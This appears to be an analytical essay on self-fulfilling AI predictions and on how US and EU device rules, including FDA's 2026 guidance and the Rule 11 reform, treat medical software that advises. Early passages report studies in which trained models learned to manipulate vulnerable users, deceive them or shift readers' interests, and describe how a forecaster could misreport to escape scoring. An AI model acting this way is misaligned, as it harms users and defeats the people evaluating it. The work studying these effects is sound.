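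Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad forecast. In a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, the same method improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Rotating models between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the simple test but not in the news service. The researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the training method can make the shift worse but does not measure how large it would be among real readers.

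A hospital could recreate this selection by accident if it tried several models on different wards and kept the one with the highest AUC after deployment. It could choose the radiotherapy model, whose AUC rose because patients lost an effective treatment. Consequence invariance would rule this out, since it forbids developers from choosing between versions based on the errors each makes after deployment.

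Language models can learn to manipulate people even when all they do is reply to messages. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A test of such a model on a typical sample of 100 users would include only about two whom it manipulates.

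Developers can try to anticipate such effects before release. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns from data how users' preferences respond to recommendations, then penalizes a recommender for shifting them in unwanted ways. In simulations, penalized recommenders caused shifts closer to those the researchers defined as safe. Outside simulations, developers can't observe users' preferences directly, so they can check the method only by how well it predicts users' behaviour.

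### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally and at random, the system hides its answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens. With E equal to 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise,

reward = E × S(forecast, outcome)

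Here S is a proper scoring rule. A hidden answer cannot influence anything, so the oracle scores best by reporting the probability that the event would happen if nobody read the forecast.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would come true is 10.5.

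A counterfactual oracle would suit the sepsis alerts better, because it would continue to predict the risk patients would face without an alert. But hiding a prediction means withholding an alert, and patients die as a result, as they do in a held-out group. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the system's model of the world. No patient would then lose an alert, but the forecast would be only as reliable as the model.

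Developers could instead train a model as if its forecasts had no influence, by repeatedly refitting it to the outcomes that followed its last forecast. Like the coin forecaster who kept retraining, the bank's model would settle on the self-consistent forecast, here 50 percent. But if several forecasts are self-consistent, the one the model reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if announced. Under their formula, a model that starts at 59 percent will move down to 10, and one that starts at 61 will move up to 90, so whether the bank is likely to survive would depend on an accident of training.

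In the Scientist AI design, separate code would choose between self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, which is better than leaving the choice to chance. But if the code publishes a 10 percent chance that a bank will fail, instead of 90 percent, in order to save the bank, it is choosing an action, so its developers need evidence that the choice leads to a better outcome.

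### A forecast for each action

Asking for a separate forecast for each option seems to fit the decision better, but it can reward misreporting, according to a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that Oesterheld and colleagues cite. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's chance of survival with surgery and with drugs, then chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. Only the forecast for the chosen treatment can be scored. If the true chances are 60 percent with surgery and 10 percent with drugs, an honest forecast of q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), or 0.24 for surgery and 0.09 for drugs. By claiming that surgery offers only a 5 percent chance, a forecaster could lead the doctor to choose drugs and so receive a lower expected error. The lie would go undiscovered because the patient would not have the surgery.

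Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. If every option has some chance of selection, and the scorer divides each score by the chosen option's chance, honest forecasts score best again. This division works like inverse propensity weighting. The drawback is that the decision-maker will sometimes choose an option that looks worse, just as some patients in randomized trials get the treatment that looks worse.

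An honest forecast of what happens if a patient gets a drug may describe the patients who usually get it rather than the effect of giving it. If the infection records omit severity, the forecasts with and without the drug would be accurate for patients treated as before, but a doctor who compared them would withhold a drug that saves lives. The doctor needs to know what would happen if someone intervened, so confounding is still a problem. Bengio and colleagues design their predictor to answer questions about interventions, but they leave open whether its data would be good enough to assess the hazards correctly.

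A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool AI argument, pointed out another ambiguity. The tool could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the tool outputs that action. These predictions differ whenever doctors reject some of the advice.

A hospital could avoid asking for these forecasts by showing doctors a single risk score and letting them decide what to do. That is sensible when doctors already know what each treatment does. Otherwise, each doctor has to guess the effect of treatment, and doctors may act differently on the same score. Evaluators then have no defined policy to test, as in Wisconsin's schools.

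## What United States device rules ask of software that advises

Software that only makes predictions can still be regulated as a medical device in the United States. An alarm that warns a doctor of possible sepsis is a medical device, while software that lists suitable cholesterol drugs for the doctor to choose from usually isn't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides such cases by looking at what data the software analyzes, who receives its output and whether that person can check the reasoning behind it.

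### Four conditions for avoiding review

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for the care of a patient. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
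2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

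FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding and consists mostly of examples.

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists cholesterol-lowering drugs suited to a patient | Exempt | A professional chooses from the list |
| Suggests several options for intravenous fluids after daily blood tests | Exempt | A professional chooses from the options |
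| Highlights abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyzes an image |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from a patient's records | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient to take | Device | The user is not a professional, and the decision is urgent |

The exempt products in the table must also let the doctor review the basis for their recommendations. Google's retinopathy classifier would be a device because it analyzes images of the eye. The AI Clinician would almost certainly be one too, since it recommends a specific dose for a patient whose treatment cannot wait. Some cases are harder to classify because FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information, such as a single laboratory glucose result, and a pattern, such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

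Two of FDA's examples are programs that analyze outcomes reported in clinical studies to rank treatments for a patient, one for chemotherapy and the other for depression. FDA exempts the chemotherapy program, which gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, but regulates the depression program, which does neither. The maker of the chemotherapy program does not have to show FDA that patients do better when doctors follow its ranking, although ranking drugs by their likely benefit is a causal claim.

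The government can bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone would have to discover the harm first, and a hospital may not notice that a plausible treatment recommendation is causing deaths.

### Reviewing the basis for advice

The exemption relies on the professional to catch mistakes. This is reasonable for a warning about a drug interaction or a reminder based on a guideline. The doctor can look up the guideline and see whether the patient meets its criteria, and an FDA review of every such reminder would delay useful software for little gain. To help the doctor, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the data and method in plain language, and flag missing information about the patient. It also asks them to describe the results of any clinical studies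 that validated the software, but it does not say those studies must show better outcomes.

These disclosures are much less helpful when a system has learned its advice from past records. Suppose a developer trains a system on the infection records without including severity. The system recommends withholding the drug, and the developer truthfully reports on the label that treated patients died more often than untreated ones. A doctor could review this basis and find it persuasive, although the drug saves lives.

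FDA recommends that the inputs include all material information, and severity is clearly material. But FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so the developer decides whether anything important is missing. Human review is not a reliable safeguard either, since harmful recommendations reached the final notes in the Kenyan clinics.

It is also odd to exempt treatment advice but not image analysis because a professional can check the advice, when a finding on a scan is easier to check. Regulating image classifiers still makes sense, because many of their users cannot read the images themselves. Hall Render's law-firm summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), describes a similar concern at FDA about software that takes measurements or processes signals. This concern justifies reviewing classifiers, but it is no reason to review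 treatment advice less.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA had issued an earlier version of the guidance in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29.

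The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the 2022 passage that made software a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution". FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

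This concession is limited, because software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" still fails the third condition and so is still legally a device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA may change its position on enforcement.

FDA does not define "clinically appropriate" but gives examples. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another assigns people with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. Doctors could reasonably disagree about the right care for many of these patients.

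Claiming that only one option is appropriate means claiming that the alternatives would be worse for the patient. If a guideline backed by strong trials names a single treatment, there may already be enough evidence for that claim. But if a model picks one of several accepted antibiotics, its developer needs to show that the choice is better than the others. Under the new policy, the developer could make the claim without showing this and so avoid a review that might have tested it.

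The new guidance is also more lenient towards risk scores. The FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The same software would remain under review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to check the prediction.

FDA has therefore kept urgency as a reason to regulate software, but moved it from the third condition to the fourth. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still counts. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

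The discussion of automation bias also moved to the fourth condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's analysis, criticizes FDA for citing only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern. The citation is weak, but later experiments with doctors support the concern. A better objection is that lack of time is only part of the problem, since the doctors in the intensive care simulation had no time pressure and still missed some unsafe recommendations.

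### Two ways to automate insulin dosing

Once software counts as a device, the evidence its maker needs depends largely on its risk and on what is already on the market. FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Many class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. This comparison with another device does not necessarily show that patients do better with the new product than without it. Medical Device Network reports that developers have evaluated many AI devices sold in the United States mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which FDA says are not designed to predict behaviour in dynamic, real-world settings.

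Automated insulin controllers face a more demanding rule. These programs use readings from a continuous glucose monitor to adjust the insulin a pump delivers, without asking anyone to approve each dose. The federal regulation on interoperable automated glycemic controllers puts them in class II with special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Manufacturers must provide clinical data showing that the controller performs appropriately in the people and situations it is meant for. They must also test whether users can operate it safely, and FDA can require them to collect data after the controller goes on sale.

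Among the rules considered here, this one comes closest to requiring evidence that patients benefit. Because the controller delivers the doses it chooses, a clinical study of its performance measures what happens to patients who receive those doses. But the regulation lets FDA decide what level of performance is appropriate and does not require a randomized comparison. A study without a control group could show that patients spent most of the day in the target glucose range, but not how much of that time was due to the controller.

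UpDoc's product for managing drug doses uses a language model but has much less freedom over treatment. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA cleared the product through the 510(k) process on December 23, 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, with a clinician supervising. The smart speaker that Nayak and colleagues tested had the same division of labour.

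This design makes the evidence easier to supply because, if the protocol is sound, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the language model collects the right facts, applies the protocol faithfully and explains the result clearly. Testers can check all three against known correct answers. The clearance therefore provides little evidence about whether a version that learned its own dosing policy would be safe.

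After the summer of 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. That appears to conflict with the UpDoc clearance, but UpDoc may not have been selling the product yet, or the reporter may not have counted a product whose treatment decisions come from fixed rules.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Its original submission can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes some planned changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission each time. Such a plan suits a classifier that its developer wants to retrain regularly on new, correctly labeled images.

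A plan that tests only accuracy could allow a harmful update to software that gives advice. Suppose the maker of the sepsis alerts is allowed to retrain the model every year, as long as the new version is at least as accurate as the old one on the latest records. After a year of successful alerts, the retrained version would pass, because it ranks patients in the same order as the old one and is better calibrated to the latest records. The alerts would then stop, and deaths would rise again.

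The manufacturer could prevent this by also testing each update on records from before the alerts began. The new version would fail that test because it would predict a 15 percent risk for a group in which 40 percent died. A plan could also limit how many recommendations an update may change without a new trial.

Change control plans are harder to write for generative AI. Hall Render notes that a developer may change the model, its prompts, the documents it retrieves or its safety filters, and may be unable to specify all of these changes in advance. Many products also depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update on its own schedule. A manufacturer can negotiate for advance notice of updates or for the right to stay on a fixed version. FDA has suggested letting foundation model developers file confidential information about their models,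 which manufacturers could refer to in their own submissions. This would help FDA understand the model, but each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

### Assessing generative AI like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, whose inputs and outputs can be too varied to test exhaustively. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

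The paper sketches a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information that does not direct action, to directing action, to acting under supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives several of FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that autonomously starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient. Information alone can also be high-risk. According to Innolitics, FDA rates advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk, but rates advice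 on adjusting long-acting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs emergency care, much higher.

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Personalized, specific advice could count as directive even if it avoided words such as "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" might make no difference. A conversation that starts with general information could also turn into instructions, so FDA is considering realistic conversations as a whole. FDA would also count needless referrals as harm, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would catch every emergency but cause anxiety and unnecessary care.

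This describes advice better than the distinction between a list and a single recommendation does. But the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Software that meets the four statutory conditions would stay outside the scheme even if its bad advice could kill a patient.

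For products within the scheme, FDA suggests an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first run benchmark tests on the finished product, chosen from ten areas according to the product's risk. These include recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's intended role, calculating doses for patients with poor kidney function, and performing consistently across dialects and levels of literacy. A system that acts in several steps might also have to show that it stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

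The manufacturer would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, using one or more of five methods:

| Method | What it can show about the advice |
|---|---|
| Run the product on past patients' records | How it would have responded to real cases |
| Run it silently during current care | How it responds to live data |
| Have actors play patients | How it behaves in a conversation |
| Have clinicians judge its responses to real cases | Whether experts consider the advice appropriate |
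| Run a prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial | What happens to patients, and in a randomized trial whether the advice caused it |

FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. This is a practical way to find incompetent advice, but it measures agreement with experts, not benefit to patients. Scoring RL-DITR's insulin doses against an expert panel has the same limitation.

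Doctors qualify without a trial showing that their patients do better. That is a more convincing argument for waiving such a trial when software applies established guidelines than when it has learned a new dosing policy. Doctors mostly prescribe treatments that other people have tested, but a newly learned policy has no such evidence behind it. A doctor's bad habit also harms only that doctor's patients, while the software could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

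### Trading evidence for monitoring

The paper's most consequential suggestion may be that FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the question of whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for "greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". Innolitics, whose author proposed a similar trade to FDA in 2024, argues strongly for it. The firm says that a study before launch tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted.

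Innolitics is right that trials can quickly become outdated, as the Penda trial did. But accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward makes sense only if monitoring can supply the missing evidence. FDA suggests three methods: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model. These methods mostly can't supply that evidence for software that gives advice.

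If a system had always recommended slightly too high a dose for everyone, its benchmark results would not change, no drift would occur, and a reviewer might not notice the error. Reviewing samples can also miss rare errors. Clinicians who checked 200 outputs a month from a system that recommended a fatal overdose once in 2,000 cases would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing one in a given month.

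Monitoring could make up for weaker evidence before sale if it included a fair comparison. FDA could, for example, let a manufacturer sell a promising product on condition that hospitals introduce it to their wards in random order and report patient outcomes. Comparing the early wards with those still waiting would provide evidence about whether the advice works, and the manufacturer would have income in the meantime. None of the three methods FDA describes would require such a comparison.

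Public comments closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500, offering widely varied advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked FDA to refine them, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

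The providers have a good case that developers should be responsible for showing performance before sale, since a hospital usually cannot inspect the model or its training data. But a developer cannot run a fair comparison on the wards without the hospital's help. Agreement may be hard to reach. When the FDA earlier requested comments on monitoring AI devices, MedTech Dive reports, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

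*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on November 3 that FDA plans to develop a policy, which could take years. Covington recalls that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but that key guidance followed years later. Yet FDA began accepting change control plans in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorized them. Developers may again learn from FDA's decisions on individual products what evidence it will accept, long before it publishes any guidance.

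## What European and international device rules ask

The European Union has no exemption for treatment advice that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs, which FDA exempts, would therefore count as a device in Europe. It would still need to be assigned a class, which can be I, IIa, IIb or III in order of increasing risk.

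Manufacturers certify class I software themselves. For a higher class, they need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organization, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The class therefore determines who checks the evidence for a piece of advice and, to a lesser extent, what evidence is required.

### Ranking software by its effect on care

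European regulators use a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, to help interpret their software rule. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device*, published in 2014 and usually called N12, ranks software by how serious the patient's situation is and what the output is for. Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action, for example by controlling a pump or detecting a disease. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next step, for example by predicting the risk of a disease or helping doctors use a drug safely. It "informs clinical management" if it only lists options or gathers information, and nobody will act on it right away.

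| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The grid's two axes resemble those in FDA's 2026 discussion paper, but N12 puts treating and diagnosing in one column. Software that detects a stroke on a scan and software that delivers a clot-dissolving drug are both in category IV. A program that recommends a dose of the drug for a doctor to approve is in category III, below the stroke detector.

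This is a reasonable ranking of danger, since a missed stroke and a wrong dose can both kill a patient. But two products in the same category may need very different evidence. Testers can compare the stroke detector's output with later scans, but no scan shows which dose would have been best.

In January 2025, the Forum supplemented N12 with N81, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), which covers software inside hardware as well as standalone programs. N81 lists features that a manufacturer should consider when describing a product and its risks. It does not assign classes, and N12 remains the framework for ranking software, according to APACMed (2025), an Asia-Pacific trade body for medical technology.

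One of these features is the type of output. N81 again groups predictions with advice, counting a probability, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a recommended dose all as a "clinical interpretation or intervention". Timing, another feature, partly separates them, because a prediction of a future diagnosis comes early in a patient's care, while a recommended dose comes late, just before somebody acts. N81 also grades autonomy, from output that a user considers before deciding, to software that acts unless a supervisor stops it, to software that acts alone.

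According to IMDRF, experts have not agreed on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so it can help to set that probability to 1 and estimate the risk from the other factors. For a dosing adviser, this means assuming that it will give dangerous advice, then asking how likely someone is to follow it and how badly the patient would be hurt. This is a cautious way to look for errors, but the radiotherapy model's predictions harmed patients even though they were correct. An engineer who looked only for wrong outputs would have missed that danger.

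Answering one of N81's optional questions might have revealed it. The question covers harm that occurs long after the software is used but results from decisions its output prompted. In N81's worked example, a program looks for people with prediabetes and shows doctors only those above a threshold. Doctors are not told about the others, some of whom may need care.

### Europe's current rule

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

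The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, explains the rule in guidance first published in 2019 and revised in June 2025. The guidance converts N12's category IV to European class III, category III to class IIb, and categories II and I to class IIa. This leaves almost nothing in class I, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that the rule has been heavily criticised for this reason.

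Other rules can raise the class further. Software that controls hardware is in at least the same class as the hardware. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it treats the patient, as in an insulin pump that sets its own dose from glucose readings. The United States puts the software for such pumps in class II. European law therefore distinguishes between advising and acting, but Rule 11 treats predicting and advising alike.

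### The Commission's rewrite

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules, including a new Rule 11. The new rule would put software in class I by default, with these exceptions:

| Class | Where the output is meant for use |
|---|---|
| III | A critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration |
| IIb | A serious situation, with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery; or driving management in a critical situation |
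| IIa | A non-serious situation; or driving management in a serious situation; or informing management in a critical or serious one |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads this as a targeted reduction that would spare manufacturers disproportionate certification. On that reading, more manufacturers could certify their own software.

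COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) argues the opposite, that no software could remain in class I. COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging, health IT and similar products, reasons that every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and that the exception for class IIa covers non-serious situations without further conditions. Gleiss Lutz calls the new default a fundamental change but sees the same problem in the wording.

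COCIR reads the text correctly, but probably not as the Commission meant it. The exceptions closely follow N12's grid but never mention treating or diagnosing. If the Commission meant the entries with no stated purpose to cover only software that treats or diagnoses, software that drives or informs management in a non-serious situation would stay in class I. Adding "treats or diagnoses" to those entries would settle the question.

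Without them, the wording could also put software in a higher class. When several parts of a rule apply, the highest class applies. A program that informs doctors about a patient in a critical condition fits the description of class IIa, but it might also fit class III, because the situation carries a risk of death. COCIR points out that the text does not make clear whether that risk must come from the software, the disease or something else.

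COCIR also objects that manufacturers choose how to describe a product's intended purpose, which largely determines its class. Two companies could sell nearly identical dosing software, with one describing it as "driving" treatment and the other as "informing" it. Under the current rule, the wording usually matters less because both products need review by a notified body. If the wording separated class I from the higher classes, it would determine whether anyone outside the company reviewed the software.

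### Professional oversight as a test

COCIR proposes replacing the distinction between driving and informing with one based on whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for critical or serious situations would be class IIa if a professional oversees it; otherwise it would be class III in critical situations and IIb in serious ones. Software for non-serious situations would always be class I.

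One advantage of this test is that an inspector can see whether a doctor has to approve each dose, which is easier than deciding whether a sentence on a screen drives or informs. The test also accounts for the greater risk to a patient who follows insulin advice at home without a doctor reviewing it. COCIR requires the professional to be able to review and reject the output in time, and says that nominal oversight is not enough.

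But its definition of oversight is broad enough to cover two very different protections. A doctor may approve every dose, or approve none and monitor the software's performance over time, perhaps on a dashboard that detects drift. A dashboard that tracked only patients' characteristics would have missed the rise in deaths in the sepsis example. Yet such monitoring could lower software for critical situations from class III to class IIa.

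Having a doctor approve every dose is a stronger safeguard, but the intensive care simulation showed that it is imperfect. An inspector can confirm that the software has a button for rejecting advice without learning whether doctors can tell which advice to reject.

COCIR is only half right to present its test as closer to N81 than the Commission's text is. N81 does treat autonomy as an important feature, but it also recommends ranking software by its risk before any controls are applied. COCIR instead lowers the class because it expects oversight to reduce the remaining risk. If the class determines how much outside review a product gets, a manufacturer could receive less scrutiny because of a safeguard that nobody has tested.

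### Two products, several answers

The table shows how the rules would probably classify a cardiovascular risk score that family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, and a program that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock, where a doctor approves every dose.

| Rule | Risk score | Dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11 | IIa | IIb or III |
| Commission's text, read like N12's grid | IIa or I | IIb |
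| Commission's text, read literally | IIb or IIa | III |
| COCIR's test | IIa or I | IIa |

The risk score often has two possible classes because it is unclear how serious the situation is. In the examples COCIR takes from the Forum, predicting cardiac risk belongs to serious situations and managing cholesterol to non-serious ones. A score that predicts heart attacks to decide who needs a cholesterol drug fits both examples.

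Septic shock is a critical condition. Because a doctor approves its recommendations, the adviser counts under the current guidance as a program that drives management, which points to class IIb. But the wording of Rule 11 itself points to class III, since a decision about the dose could kill the patient.

None of these rules gives a program a higher class for recommending a treatment instead of predicting an illness. The adviser usually gets a higher class than the risk score, but only because septic shock is more dangerous than high cholesterol. A program that predicts sepsis for the same intensive care doctors would also drive management in a critical situation, so the guidance would put it in class IIb as well. COCIR's test would put both in class IIa.

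Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position on the Commission's proposal by December 3, 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the proposal but added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position on December 8. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the full Parliament has to approve it.

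TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection companies, responded to the Council's vote in *Medizinprodukte*, welcoming some progress but warning of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, just as COCIR's members have an interest in avoiding them.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". If they work by inference, a risk score and a dosing adviser are therefore both AI systems, and the definition places no extra duty on the adviser.

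Medical AI counts as high-risk under the Act if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. Software that moved down to class I under Rule 11 would therefore no longer need that assessment or be subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

One of those duties requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also calls for these people to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that such awareness is a modest safeguard.

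The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could help with the sepsis alerts that stop after retraining, although it is less clear that the duty applies when a developer retrains the model once a year and ships a new version. Systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act leaves it mainly to the device rules to address whether recommendations help patients.

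The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, in its device reform, it proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead have been able to add AI requirements to the device rules, taking the Act's requirements into account. It argued that two overlapping sets of requirements could stifle innovation.

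Parliament and the Council rejected that change in a deal on May 7, 2026. Gleiss Lutz reports that devices will stay under the full set of high-risk duties, but that the Commission will be able to limit those duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Formal equivalence would not be very reassuring for a dosing adviser if both laws relied on a doctor to notice bad advice.

### More review, but not necessarily better evidence

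On paper, the MDR demands more than the American 510(k) process does. Every manufacturer, even of a class I device, has to carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. But the regulation defines clinical benefit broadly, to include better diagnosis and a positive effect on how doctors manage patients. The maker of a dosing adviser might therefore be able to claim a benefit without showing that fewer patients die.

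A higher class mainly brings more checking. A notified body examines the documentation, and the manufacturer has to report on safety more often. This has some value for software that gives advice, because a good reviewer could ask how the developer dealt with confounding, or whether the data included enough patients who received the recommended dose. But the reviewer can only assess the evidence the manufacturer supplies.

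For class III devices, however, manufacturers normally have to run a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), with exceptions such as some modified versions of existing devices. The investigation does not have to be randomized or include a control group.

Very little software is in class III. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software products in the EU's device database, which was still incomplete. All three were for programming implanted nerve stimulators, and they were in class III because of the implants, not because of Rule 11. If a notified body accepted class IIb for the vasopressor adviser, its maker could sell it without a clinical investigation.

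COCIR wants to abolish class III for independent software. It argues that clinical investigations are often poorly suited to diagnostic software, and that a study of past cases may give stronger evidence. This is a good argument for a program that detects melanoma, because researchers can test the program on thousands of old photographs with known diagnoses. The argument fails for a dosing adviser, because past cases do not show what would have happened on another dose. A rule that treats the two products alike will either require an unnecessary study of the melanoma detector or allow the dosing adviser onto the market without a necessary one.

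The Commission's reform would also reduce checks on devices. Notified bodies would assess the documentation of only one representative device in each group or category of class IIa and most class IIb devices. Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually. Expert panels would no longer routinely review the clinical assessments of class IIb devices that deliver medicines.

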